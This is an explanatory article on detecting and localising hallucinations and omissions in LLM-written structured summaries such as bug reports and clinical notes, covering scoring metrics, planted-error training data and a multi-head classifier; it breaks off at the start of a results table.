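# Detecting hallucinated summaries and locating the affected parts of structured documents

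## What a detector of hallucinated summaries has to decide

Many working documents are structured, meaning that they have named parts that each have a set role. A bug report, in which a user describes a fault in a program to its developers, usually has separate fields for the steps that reproduce the fault, what the program does and what it should do. A clinical note has a history, an examination, an assessment and a plan. People increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to produce such documents from looser material such as a rambling complaint or a recorded consultation. The result reads fluently whether or not it is right. Researchers call content that the source does not support a hallucination. Content that the summary should include but leaves out is an omission, and some studies count omissions as hallucinations.

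A hallucination detector is a program that compares a summary with its source and flags hallucinations. For a structured summary, it has to decide whether there is an error, which section contains it, and what kind of error it is. The first task is called detection and the second localisation, which can also narrow the error down to a sentence or a few words.

The discussion uses an invented example throughout. A web browser user writes that they opened Settings, chose Privacy, ticked "Delete cookies on close" and restarted. The box was then unticked, but it should have stayed ticked. A language model turns this into a summary with three sections.

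| Section | Text of the summary | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | Open Settings, choose Privacy, tick "Delete cookies on close", clear the cache, restart | Addition: "clear the cache" |
| Actual behaviour | The box is unticked after the restart | None |
| Expected behaviour | Not specified | Omission: the box should stay ticked |

If a detector only flags a summary as wrong, the developer has to reread the whole report, and the summary has saved no time. If it also identifies the affected sections and the kinds of error, the developer can strike out one step and look up one sentence. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) built a single classifier that gives all three answers for bug report summaries.

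Early detectors only judged whether a text contained a hallucination. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check a text sentence by sentence but counted the whole output as hallucinated if any sentence failed. They also trained a second model to mark the hallucinated words. In *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors that mark words, Huang and Lane (2026) explain that detectors moved away from verdicts on the whole response because these do not show where the error is, so nobody can act on them.

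### Faithful to the source or true in the world

A summary is faithful when its source supports everything in it, which is not the same as being true. If clearing the cache really is needed to trigger the bug but the user forgot to write it down, adding that step makes the summary unfaithful, even though the step is true and useful. Similarly, if the browser's designers meant the box to reset at every restart, the user is wrong that "it should stay ticked", but a faithful summary still has to repeat the claim.

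Detectors for summaries mostly test faithfulness to the source rather than truth about the world, because only the source is at hand. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes this choice explicit. It adapts an annotation protocol by Thomson and Reiter that let annotators check facts on the internet. In the adapted version, annotators check facts against a single section of the hospital record, which is treated as the only truth about the patient. Even a doctor's summary can then contain "hallucinations", because it may include a fact that the doctor knew but had recorded elsewhere or not at all.

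General advice is hard to classify consistently. Hegselmann and colleagues accept advice such as "take your medications as prescribed" without support in the record. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted advice about follow-up care as hallucination whenever the original note did not mention it, although they found the advice was often appropriate for the patient. The same sentence can therefore be acceptable in one dataset and an error in another, so a detector trained on one will appear to make errors when tested on the other.

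Unfaithful content also comes in two forms. In the usual division, which Wang and colleagues describe, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. "Clear the cache" is extrinsic, whereas a claim in the summary that the box was still ticked after the restart would have been intrinsic.

### The faulty place and the place that shows the fault

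The location of an error can mean a place in the summary or a place in the source, and a contradiction has both. If the summary said the box was still ticked, the wrong words would be in its second section, and the words that refute them would be in the user's sentence about the unticked box.

Each error in the example can be tied to specific words in only the summary or only the bug report. The added step appears in the summary, but no single sentence in the bug report refutes it; the evidence is that the step is missing from the user's whole list. The omitted content is in the user's words "it should stay ticked", but the summary has no false words to mark, only a section where that content belongs. The entry "Not specified" would be correct if the user had said nothing on the matter. This is one reason omissions are harder to detect. It is also an argument for using sections as the unit,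 since an omission belongs to a section even when there are no words to mark.

Human annotators handle the asymmetry by checking each document against the other. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors looked for hallucinations by checking whether the transcript of a consultation supported each sentence of the generated clinical note. They then looked for omissions by going through the transcript sentence by sentence and checking whether the note included what mattered clinically. For each sentence under review, the annotation software highlighted the closest match in the other document.

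Some automatic detectors also match parts of the output to parts of the input. The method in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) hides a stretch of the output and measures how confidently a model can predict it from each stretch of the input. The input stretch that gives the highest confidence is treated as the evidence. If even that confidence is low, the output stretch is probably a hallucination. Because the method starts from words in the output, it can't detect omissions.

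### How researchers score the answers

Suppose a detector reads the cookie summary and flags only the steps. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 1 out of 1. Its recall, the share of the faulty sections that it found, is 1 out of 2. The usual combined score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. A crude detector that flags all three sections would score higher on a summary this bad, with a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. The scores only become informative over many summaries, including clean ones.

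In a hypothetical set of twenty summaries that includes the cookie summary, fifteen contain an error. The cookie summary has two faulty sections and the other fourteen have one each, which makes sixteen faulty sections in total.

| Section | Faulty | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Actual behaviour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
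| Expected behaviour | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |

There are two ways to reduce these results to one number. The macro average is the mean of the three F1 scores, 0.62. The micro average is a single F1 computed from the pooled counts (10 found, 6 missed, 2 false alarms), which is 0.71. The micro average is higher because most of the errors are in the steps, where this detector is good. The detector missed three of the four errors in expected behaviour, and these misses lower the macro average more because it gives expected behaviour the same weight as the steps.

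Macro averages are also used to score the yes-or-no verdict. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of LLM responses that draw on software tools, averages the F1 for finding faulty responses with the F1 for recognising clean ones. This lowers the score of a detector that gives every summary the same verdict. A detector that called all twenty summaries faulty would get 0.86 for the faulty class and 0 for the clean class, so its macro-F1 would be 0.43.

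When the detector marks words instead of sections, each marked stretch is a span, and the detector is scored on how well its span matches the annotator's. Suppose the annotator marked "clear the cache", which is 15 characters including spaces, and the detector marked only "the cache", which is 9. All 9 characters are correct, so precision is 1. They cover 9 of the annotator's 15, so recall is 0.6, and the character-overlap span-F1 is 0.75. A related measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of characters that both marked by the number that either marked, which here is 9/15, or 0.6. Huang and Lane point out that for any one pair of markings the two scores rise and fall together, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so they should rank detectors in much the same way.

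The stricter exact span-F1, which *Mycelium* (2026) contrasts with the character version, gives credit only for identical boundaries, so "the cache" scores 0. The main score in *ToolHACE* requires an IoU above 0.75, so "the cache" counts as both a miss and a false alarm. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), which tests detectors on code and tool output as well as on documents, also has a typed score that credits a span only when the detector names the correct category of error.

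Scores computed over different units are therefore not comparable, even for the same detector. Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to find hallucinations across six kinds of task and obtained an average F1 of 0.69 when they scored by sentence but 0.50 by token (a word or piece of a word). None of these word-level scores would count the missing expected behaviour in the cookie summary as an error unless the annotators had marked "Not specified" as the faulty text.

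### How often summaries go wrong, and in which sections

Before building their detector, Nirujan and colleagues ran a pilot to see what errors a language model makes in bug report summaries. They had Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, summarise 80 Mozilla bug reports under the three headings of the cookie example. They instructed the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where a report lacked the information. They used two length limits, 180 and 90 tokens. Three of the researchers independently labelled the results as supported, incomplete or fabricated. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

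They judged 47.9% incomplete and 12.3% fabricated. These are shares of summaries according to the abstract, but shares of summary segments according to the body of the paper. Segments seems right, because both percentages fit a total of 480, which is the number of segments in 80 reports summarized at two lengths with three sections each. That would mean 230 segments lacked something and 59 contained a fabrication, a ratio of almost four to one. Some of the imbalance must come from the set-up, because a model with only 90 tokens for three sections will leave things out. The error rates also differed between sections, and Nirujan and colleagues base their case for a section-by-section detector on this difference.

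Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo each summarise the doctor's note from every visit. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed every summary under ten headings, looking for inaccuracies, where the summary gives a different value from the note; hallucinations, where the summary gives a value and the note has none; and omissions of relevant facts.

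| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, anywhere | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination, anywhere | 42% | 64% |
| Omission, anywhere | 47% | 50% |
| Inaccuracy in Past Medical History | 1% | 10% |
| Omission in Physical Examination | 20% | 18% |
| Omission in History of Presenting Complaint | 10% | 17% |

For both models, most hallucinations were in the plan or in a section for other events. Both models date from 2023, so their hallucination rates should not be taken as those of current systems. Redaction in the data also inflated the hallucination figure. The hospital had blacked out identifying details in the notes, and GPT-4 had filled in a blacked-out passage in 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers sorted by cause. Without those cases and the unrecorded follow-up advice, the share of GPT-4 summaries with no errors rises from 33% to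 47%.

Reviewers agreed least often about omissions (91.9% of the time, against 95.8% for inaccuracies). Williams and colleagues attribute this to differing views of what a summary should include. A bug report leaves less room for such disagreement because its template has a heading for expected behaviour. A summary that omits a stated expectation is therefore incomplete by the template's standard.

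The study by Asgari and colleagues is larger, and its rates look far lower. They had GPT-4 write notes from 25 mock consultations under each of 18 experimental set-ups, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The notes also wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

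Much of the gap between this study's rate and the 42% in San Francisco arises because this study measured hallucinations per sentence. A note had about 29 sentences, and if hallucinations fell at random at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, roughly a third of the notes would contain at least one. They did not fall at random, since a single set-up, in which the model first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191. The choice of unit also distorts the comparison between error types. There were nine omissions for every hallucination, but the omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because it is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product the prompts came from, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable overall rates.

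Asgari and colleagues report that major hallucinations, those that could change diagnosis or treatment, were most common in the plan (21%), assessment (10.5%) and symptoms (5.2%) sections. These figures describe how the errors were spread over the note, but not how likely a given plan is to contain one, which a reader would want to know when deciding where to look. A long section tends to contain more errors simply because it is long. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, 9 of 19 hallucinations concerned physical function, which is presumably also what much of a rehabilitation summary is about.

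Even so, the two larger clinical studies found similar patterns. Invented content is concentrated in the plan, where a model can easily add the advice that usually follows a diagnosis. Omissions are concentrated in what the patient reported and what the doctor found. Asgari and colleagues traced 55% of the major omissions to the patient's current problems and only 10% to explanations and plans. Because section and error type are related, a detector could in principle infer one from the other.

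The studies disagree about whether hallucinations or omissions are worse. Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinations as major, against 17% of omissions. In the San Francisco study, a physician scored the potential harm of GPT-4's errors from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67, against 0.42 for hallucinations. Definitions probably explain part of the disagreement, since the San Francisco study counted harmless follow-up advice as hallucination, which lowered the average for hallucinations.

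## Building training data by planting errors in known sections

Training a detector to name the faulty section requires examples that mark it, but real errors provide few of them. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two experts check 1,161 peer reviews from the machine learning conference NeurIPS against the reviewed papers. The experts found 20 hallucinations.

A detector needs far more than that. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained the same classifier on larger and larger portions of HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote the faulty half of the examples. The classifier learned nothing useful from 2,100 examples (an F1 of 0.01) but reached an F1 of 0.70 with 5,300. If half of those 5,300 had to be real errors, and errors were as rare as in the NeurIPS reviews, experts would have to check about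 150,000 reviews to find enough.

Having people check summaries for hallucinations is expensive, and *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a detector that explains its verdicts, adds that annotators often disagree. Huang and Lane pooled all six available datasets in which people had marked hallucinated words. Nirujan and colleagues found no such dataset covering the sections of bug report summaries.

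Researchers therefore plant errors in correct text. If a model adds the step "clear the cache" to a correct summary of the cookie report, the new summary has a known error type (addition) in a known section (steps to reproduce). Deleting "the box should stay ticked" creates a removal error in the expected behaviour section. Nobody has to search for the error afterwards, and one correct summary can yield several faulty ones. But the researchers decide how often each error occurs and what it looks like, so planted data can't show how often real summaries contain errors.

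### From a filed bug report to a labelled pair

Nirujan and colleagues needed loosely written bug reports paired with structured summaries, so they started with structured reports and generated the loosely written versions. BugsRepo, a collection of bug reports from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, includes 10,351 reports with all three fields. After discarding unusable records, they had 10,304, filed between January 2021 and November 2024. Each report's fields serve as the correct summary, and Mistral-7B, a small open language model, rewrites them as a single paragraph to serve as the source.

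The rewriting must not lose any information, or the labels may be wrong. If the paragraph omits the expected behaviour, a summary that states it will be labelled "correct" even though its source doesn't support it. They tried three prompts and chose the strictest, which tells the model to stay as close as possible to the original wording, leave technical identifiers unchanged, keep all important details and explicitly separate expected and actual behaviour. They also set a low temperature (0.2) to make the output less random, and allowed longer paragraphs for longer reports. The resulting paragraphs are probably tidier than what a frustrated user would write.

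They adapted PARENT, a metric for text generated from tables, to find bad rewrites. The name stands for Precision and Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table, where an n-gram is a run of n words. Entailed precision, E_p, measures how much of the generated text appears in a human reference text or can be inferred from the table. Entailed recall, E_r, measures how much of the reference and the table the generated text covers. PARENT is the harmonic mean of the two, like F1.

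BugsRepo has no full reference paragraph for each report, only a brief summary line. Recall against that line could underrate a rewrite that faithfully reflects the fields. Nirujan and colleagues therefore measured recall against the source fields alone, written E_r(T), and took a plain average:

PARENT_table = 0.5 × E_p + 0.5 × E_r(T)

They kept rewrites that scored at least 0.50.

This filter is easier to pass than it looks because it uses a plain average, which lets high precision make up for missing content. A rewrite with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2 has lost most of the report, yet it scores 0.55 and passes. Its harmonic mean would be 0.33. The filter is especially likely to miss the loss of a short field. If the cookie paragraph reproduced the steps and the actual behaviour perfectly but dropped the expected behaviour, it would have a precision of 1, cover two of the three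 fields, and score about 0.83. Real scores are lower (the strict prompt averaged 0.564), but high precision can still offset missing content.

When a paragraph leaves out an expectation that its summary contains, both halves of the data get wrong labels. The untouched summary is labeled clean, although it contains this unsupported expectation. If the pipeline then deletes the expectation from the summary, the result is labeled a removal, although nothing in the paragraph is missing from the summary. How often this happens is unknown, but omissions are hard to learn even from correct labels.

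Nirujan and colleagues conclude that PARENT tracks the preservation of bug information best, based partly on correlations across all 10,304 rewrites. Source recall, the share of the source that a rewrite preserves, correlates at 0.79 with PARENT and 0.74 with PARENT_table. BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, correlates with them at only 0.50 and 0.47. But both PARENT scores are calculated partly from source recall, so a high correlation is largely built in. Individual rewrites with a high BERTScore and a low PARENT_table score are better evidence. They stayed close in meaning to the report but omitted or weakened what one of the fields said. Nirujan and colleagues also acknowledge that a metric based on shared words may reject a faithful paraphrase.

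The paper gives two figures for the number of reports that passed the filter. Its description of the filter lists 7,768 reports kept (75.39%) and 2,536 removed, which adds up to 10,304, but its description of the dataset lists 7,684 kept. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 84, which is too small to affect the results much.

### Altering one section at a time

About half of the remaining reports, 3,800, received a planted error, and the rest stayed as clean examples. For each report marked for corruption, the pipeline works as follows:

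1. It selects one field and one error type.
2. It gives a language model the text of that field and a prompt for that error type.
3. It cleans the output and checks it against rules specific to the type.
4. If the output fails, it tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. If every attempt fails, it keeps the last one and marks it as failed.

The dataset records the success flag and the number of attempts, so anyone training on it can leave the failures out. The counts of planted errors are:

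| Section | Addition | Removal | Reordering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 584 | 583 | 433 | 1,600 |
| Actual behaviour | 500 | 500 | none | 1,000 |
| Expected behaviour | 600 | 600 | none | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,684 | 1,683 | 433 | 3,800 |

Reordering occurs only in the steps, where sequence matters. A detector that recognises a reordering therefore gets the section for free.

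The mix of planted errors differs from what a real summariser produced in the same team's pilot. Incomplete segments outnumbered fabricated ones by almost four to one in the pilot, whereas planted additions and removals are equally common. Every faulty summary also has exactly one faulty section, so a detector never trains on a summary with two, like the cookie example. The three error types cover added, removed and reordered steps, but not changed details, such as a claim that the box was still ticked after the restart. Nirujan and colleagues accept that these types, which they drew from the 80 pilot reports, may miss subtler inconsistencies.

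### Can attention show which sections are at risk?

The uneven totals come from an attempt to predict where models hallucinate. When a transformer, the standard design for language models, processes a token, it draws on other tokens in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. Nirujan and colleagues fed the structured reports to five pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, SciBERT, DeBERTa and DistilBERT) and averaged the weights over all layers to score each section. In every model, the expected behaviour scored highest, followed by the actual behaviour and then the steps. They inferred that models make too little use of the steps and are therefore more likely to hallucinate there, so they planted the most errors in that section.

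The score for a section averages the attention over all pairs of tokens inside it:

Attn(S) = (1 / n²) × (sum of the weights from every token in S to every token in S)

Here n is the number of tokens in the section. Let p be the average share of a token's attention that stays inside the section. Each of the n tokens then contributes p to the sum, which comes to n × p. Dividing by n² leaves

Attn(S) = p / n

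The score is the share of attention kept inside the section, divided by the section's length. If half the attention stays inside, a section of 10 tokens scores 0.05 and a section of 100 tokens scores 0.005. The longer section's score is ten times lower, although its tokens attend to each other just as much.

The score would be independent of section length only if p grew in proportion to n, as it would if every token spread its attention evenly over the whole report. In a report of 200 tokens, the short section would then keep 5% of the attention and the long one 50%, and both would score 0.005. But transformers tend to favour nearby tokens and special markers, so a short section can keep much more than 5%.

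Steps are usually the longest section, and the study describes expected behaviour as typically concise, so length alone could produce the reported ranking. Agreement among five models is weak support, because the same division by length applies to all of them. Comparing p directly, or cutting the sections to equal length first, would have been a fairer test.

The argument has a second gap. The study reports "a strong correlation" between attention and susceptibility to hallucination, but its attention analysis did not count hallucinations. It measured five models' attention on correct reports, and none of those models wrote the pilot's summaries. Even if the attention results matched the pilot's error rates perfectly, the correlation would rest on only three sections.

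Nirujan and colleagues caution that attention weights "do not always map linearly to underlying model reasoning" and that the markers they inserted between sections change how attention spreads. The final allocation of planted errors also doesn't follow their ranking. If sections with less attention were meant to receive more errors, actual behaviour should have received more than expected behaviour, but it received 1,000 and expected behaviour received 1,200.

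The labels are still valid, because an added step is an error in the steps regardless of why that section was chosen. But the greater emphasis on steps is a design decision without good evidence behind it. A detector trained on these data learns from more errors in the steps than in any other section, and those errors count for more in its average scores.

### Replacing a few words instead of a whole section

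The bug report pipeline returns a complete new version of the field, so its labels identify only the section that contains the error. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) has the same limit at the paragraph level. It prompts GPT-4o to insert an invented sentence, or rewrite one to contradict the original, and then return the whole paragraph. Finding the exact words that changed requires comparing the two versions, and GPT-4o may also have changed words outside the planted error.

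In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues ask the model for only the edit, as a short piece of the original text and its replacement. An ordinary program then makes the substitution, which gives the positions of the error's first and last characters. In one example, the model replaces a real function name with the invented `set_active_device`, and the label covers only that name, not the correct code around it.

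One dataset built this way contains 74,285 examples, half of them with planted errors. The examples come from program code, the output of developer tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia. For code, the correct answers are fixes that developers had made to real GitHub projects. For the other sources, a model wrote most of the correct answers from the evidence.

The program rejects an edit if

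- the original words don't occur exactly once in the answer,
- the replacement changes nothing,
- the changed part covers too much of the answer (the prompt sets a limit of 30%),
- a supposedly invented name already appears in the evidence, or
- the new text contains a giveaway such as the word "incorrect".

Only about half of the attempted edits to code survive. Kovács and colleagues accept that loss in return for cleaner labels.

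They also dealt with correct text that the supplied source doesn't support, a problem the bug report rewrites leave open. A correct code fix may call a function defined in another file. If the detector's input lacks that file, the real function looks just like an invented one. They therefore added the missing definitions from the project as it was before the fix, and looked up the documentation of outside libraries.

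They then checked all 2,038 code examples in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, a blind second judgement followed, and the researchers settled the remaining cases by checking the original code. They kept 2,015 examples. Of 44 disputed hallucinations, 41 were genuine and 3 matched the original code. A more common defect was that the marked error was too wide. The review tightened the boundaries in 235 places, or about one span in eight, given roughly a thousand faulty examples with just under two marked spans each. Even an exact record of an edit can mark more words than are wrong. The training data and the test sets for the other sources had only the automatic checks, so they probably still contain similar defects.

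This method doesn't plant omissions, which is a serious limitation for structured summaries. Its error categories are contradictions, unsupported additions and fabricated references, all of which involve text that is present. The bug report pipeline has coarser labels, but it does produce examples of sections with missing content.

### Matching the error to the sentence

A randomly chosen type of error may not fit a randomly chosen sentence. For example, "The paper is clearly written" contains no number to falsify. Lin and colleagues addressed this by using a detailed taxonomy of errors and checking that each error suits the sentence where it is planted.

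The tree of error types started from nine broad categories, such as wrong numbers, wrong entities, exaggeration and faulty reasoning. Three language models independently divided these into finer types, and a type was kept only if at least one other model had proposed a similar one. Models then screened about 86,800 pairs of types for overlap and passed 434 to human experts, who decided which to merge. The final tree has 265 nodes. One branch runs from "Number" through "Year Discrepancy" to "Citation Year Substitution". The description at the end of each branch is the instruction for planting that error.

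Lin and colleagues started with 38,063 human reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine learning conferences. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so the team planted errors only in reviews whose main points were adopted by the meta-review, the summary a senior reviewer writes to justify the decision. The researchers concede that this makes the clean text more reliable but less varied.

Each sentence then receives a label for its topic, such as evaluation, novelty or clarity. Like the sections of a bug report, these labels determine which errors are plausible where. For example, a wrong number can go into a sentence about evaluation but seldom into one about clarity. A first check tests whether the sentence has the necessary material, such as an explicit figure, and a second tests whether the specific error would produce a believable sentence. The model Qwen3-32B then rewrites only the sentences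 that pass both checks.

The last check is weaker. The same model compares the old sentence with the new one and discards the new one if they mean the same thing. Its instructions are to treat any difference in emphasis, scope or certainty as a difference in meaning, and to choose "different" when in doubt. Sentences judged "different" stay in the dataset with the label "hallucinated", so doubtful cases get that label too.

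This check does not use the paper, so an altered sentence can pass even if it is true. Suppose a reviewer wrote that a method "improves accuracy on several datasets" and the model changes this to "on most datasets". The sentence passes because its meaning has changed, but the paper may well show improvements on most datasets. Kovács and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model the evidence and requiring an error that a reader could detect from it. The bug report pipeline is closer to *HalluPeer* here, because its model receives only the field it has to alter. A detail it adds to the actual behaviour could, by chance, already appear among the steps.

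### Clues that have nothing to do with the error

Planted errors can also train a detector to rely on the wrong clues. If a model rewrote only the faulty texts, the detector can tell them from the correct ones by the model's style, without checking the source. Such a clue, which machine learning researchers call a shortcut, raises scores on test data made in the same way but does not help elsewhere.

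*Chainpoll* (2023) reports that in HaluEval's question-answering part, planted answers averaged 66 characters and correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the planted ones. A rule that labels every answer of 25 characters or more a hallucination would therefore be right about 92% of the time on a balanced set, without using the question or the source. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found consistent length patterns across HaluEval's tasks.

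One test for shortcuts is to remove the source. When Chundru and Biswas did this with their trained classifier, its F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering and from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries. They conclude that the classifier does compare a summary with its source, and suggest that wrong answers to questions are often implausible even without one. The difference in length is a simpler explanation for the question-answering result. The summary result is more encouraging, since 0.73 is close to the 0.67 that flagging every item in a balanced set would give. However, the classifier was always given a source in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Training a second classifier without sources would show more directly how well hallucinations can be detected from the summaries alone.

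Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, criticized HaluEval more harshly. A score based only on the similarity in wording between planted and correct answers achieved an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their criticism concerns detectors that read a model's internal activity, and test prompts that contain both the right and the wrong answer. It applies less directly to bug reports, but it is a reason not to take high scores on planted errors at face value.

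How exposed a dataset is depends largely on who wrote which text:

| Data | Clean text | Faulty text |
|---|---|---|
| Nirujan and colleagues | Written by people | One section rewritten by a model |
| *Beyond Document Grounding*, code | Written by people | A few words replaced by a model |
| *Beyond Document Grounding*, other sources | Mostly written by a model | A few words replaced by a model |
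| Lin and colleagues | Written by people | Individual sentences rewritten by a model |

In the bug report data, Mistral-7B wrote the source paragraph for both clean and faulty examples, so its style doesn't reveal which are faulty. But the altered field is the only part of the summary that a model wrote, so a detector could find it by looking for the section that doesn't sound like a Mozilla user wrote it. The validation rules check whether the model made the requested kind of change, and the study has no test with the source removed, which could show whether detectors rely on style.

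The strict rewriting prompt may give the detector another shortcut. It makes the paragraph copy the wording of the fields, so a clean summary shares most of its words with its source and an added step stands out as new vocabulary. Real summaries paraphrase, so a detector that has learned to look for unfamiliar words will raise false alarms on correct sentences.

Other teams have taken precautions against shortcuts in the training data. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) identifies length and tone as likely shortcuts. It has a model describe the style of the correct texts, batch by batch, and then makes the planted errors match that description. Kovács and colleagues keep the edits small and reject telltale words. They also never include both the clean and the faulty version of the same code example, and they test on software projects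 that don't occur in the training data. If a model wrote the clean answers too, a detector can't use that model's general style to tell them from the faulty ones.

Lin and colleagues checked for this problem by training a detector on errors planted by Qwen3-32B and testing it on errors planted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Its detection F1 changed by no more than about two points. They take this as evidence that the detector doesn't rely on stylistic quirks. The result does make it unlikely that the detector relies on quirks peculiar to Qwen. But people wrote the clean sentences in every version of the test, so a detector that had only learned to tell machine prose from human prose would also have passed.

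A stricter control would have the model also reword clean sentences without changing their meaning, so that both classes carried its style. The *HalluPeer* pipeline already generates some of these sentences, but its final check discards them because they mean the same as the original. The control matters even more for bug reports because, in actual use, a language model writes the entire summary. A detector that treats machine style as a sign of error could therefore flag every section.

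## One classifier for presence, section and error type

Nirujan and colleagues used their planted errors to train a single classifier for detection, localisation and error type. Benchmarks often test these tasks separately. Lin and colleagues, for example, test error type on sentences already known to be wrong and supply the relevant evidence from the paper. The bug report classifier has to produce all three answers at once, without this information.

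### From text to three answers

The classifier starts from a pretrained transformer, which turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. To classify the whole input, it needs one vector instead of hundreds. Nirujan and colleagues combine them with attention-based pooling, which usually takes the form of a weighted average:

v = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

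Here h₁ to hₙ are the token vectors. The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1 and come from a small trainable layer that scores each token's relevance. In the cookie summary, the words "clear the cache" should receive high weights. Each task has its own pooling layer, so the three answers can depend on different parts of the text.

Each pooled vector then goes to a prediction head, a small output layer for one task.

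| Head | Options | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Clean, hallucinated | One of the two |
| Section | Steps, actual behaviour, expected behaviour | A separate yes or no for each |
| Error type | Addition, removal, reordering | Exactly one |

The section head can flag any number of sections because it gives each section an independent probability. The type head's probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted error type is the one with the highest probability.

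### Training the heads together

During training, each head has a loss, a number that grows as the head gives the right answer a lower probability. The training process adjusts the model to reduce the combined loss:

L = L_report + λ_s L_section + λ_t L_type

The factors λ_s and λ_t set how much the section and type answers count relative to the verdict on the whole report. Nirujan and colleagues don't give the values of these factors or the formulas for the three losses. The standard choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the right answer.

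Suppose a version of the cookie summary contains only the added step. Partway through training, the report head gives "hallucinated" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The section head gives the three sections 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, for an average loss of 0.23. The type head gives "addition" 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If both factors are 1, the total is 1.03 and two thirds of it comes from the type head, so the next adjustment will mainly improve the type answer. If λ_t is 0.2, the type head contributes only 0.14, so the section head has the most influence.

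Joint training is attractive because all three losses adjust the same transformer, so what the model learns about finding the faulty section may also help it recognise that there is a fault. But the tasks can also compete, so that improving one makes another worse.

Adjusting every weight in a model with billions of them takes a lot of memory, partly because common training methods store running averages for each one. Nirujan and colleagues use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. If a weight matrix W₀ turns an input x into an output y, LoRA changes the calculation to

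y = W₀x + BAx

and trains only B and A. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W₀ but contains far fewer independent numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a narrow dimension, or rank, of 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A then have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights between them, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. That is 0.4% as many.

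For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold and the memory needed for training threefold. It adds no delay when the finished model runs. In the bug report classifier, the LoRA matrices are in the transformer's attention layers and are trained together with the pooling layers and heads.

### What the input contains

The paper describes the classifier's input only as "the input bug report", which could mean the structured summary alone or the summary together with the user's paragraph. The input presumably includes both, because the classifier needs the user's paragraph to detect that "clear the cache" was added. But the paper doesn't confirm this or give the order of the two texts.

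The results also don't show whether the classifier compares a summary with its source. A classifier that saw only the summary might still recognise an added step by the style of the model that wrote it, and a reordered list by its illogical sequence, such as restarting the browser before opening Settings. Removals would be hardest, because a shortened section can look complete. The scores are indeed high for additions and reorderings and low for removals. But a classifier that uses the source could show the same pattern, since omissions are hard to detect even with the source.

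The order of the texts matters because the four models that Nirujan and colleagues fine-tuned normally process text from left to right, so each token draws only on what precedes it. If the summary came first, such a model would process "clear the cache" before it had any information about the user's own steps. Nirujan and colleagues call the transformer an encoder, although that term refers to models in which each token can draw on the whole text.

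In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark built on summaries of novels, most of the models tested were less accurate at detection when the summary came before the source. The effect may be smaller for bug reports, which are much shorter than novels, but anyone rebuilding the classifier would need to know the order of the summary and source.

### Results on planted errors

Nirujan and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They fine-tuned four open models and prompted three of them without training. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, a few-shot prompt adds solved examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step. The scores below are macro-F1.

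| Model | Method | Report | Section | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
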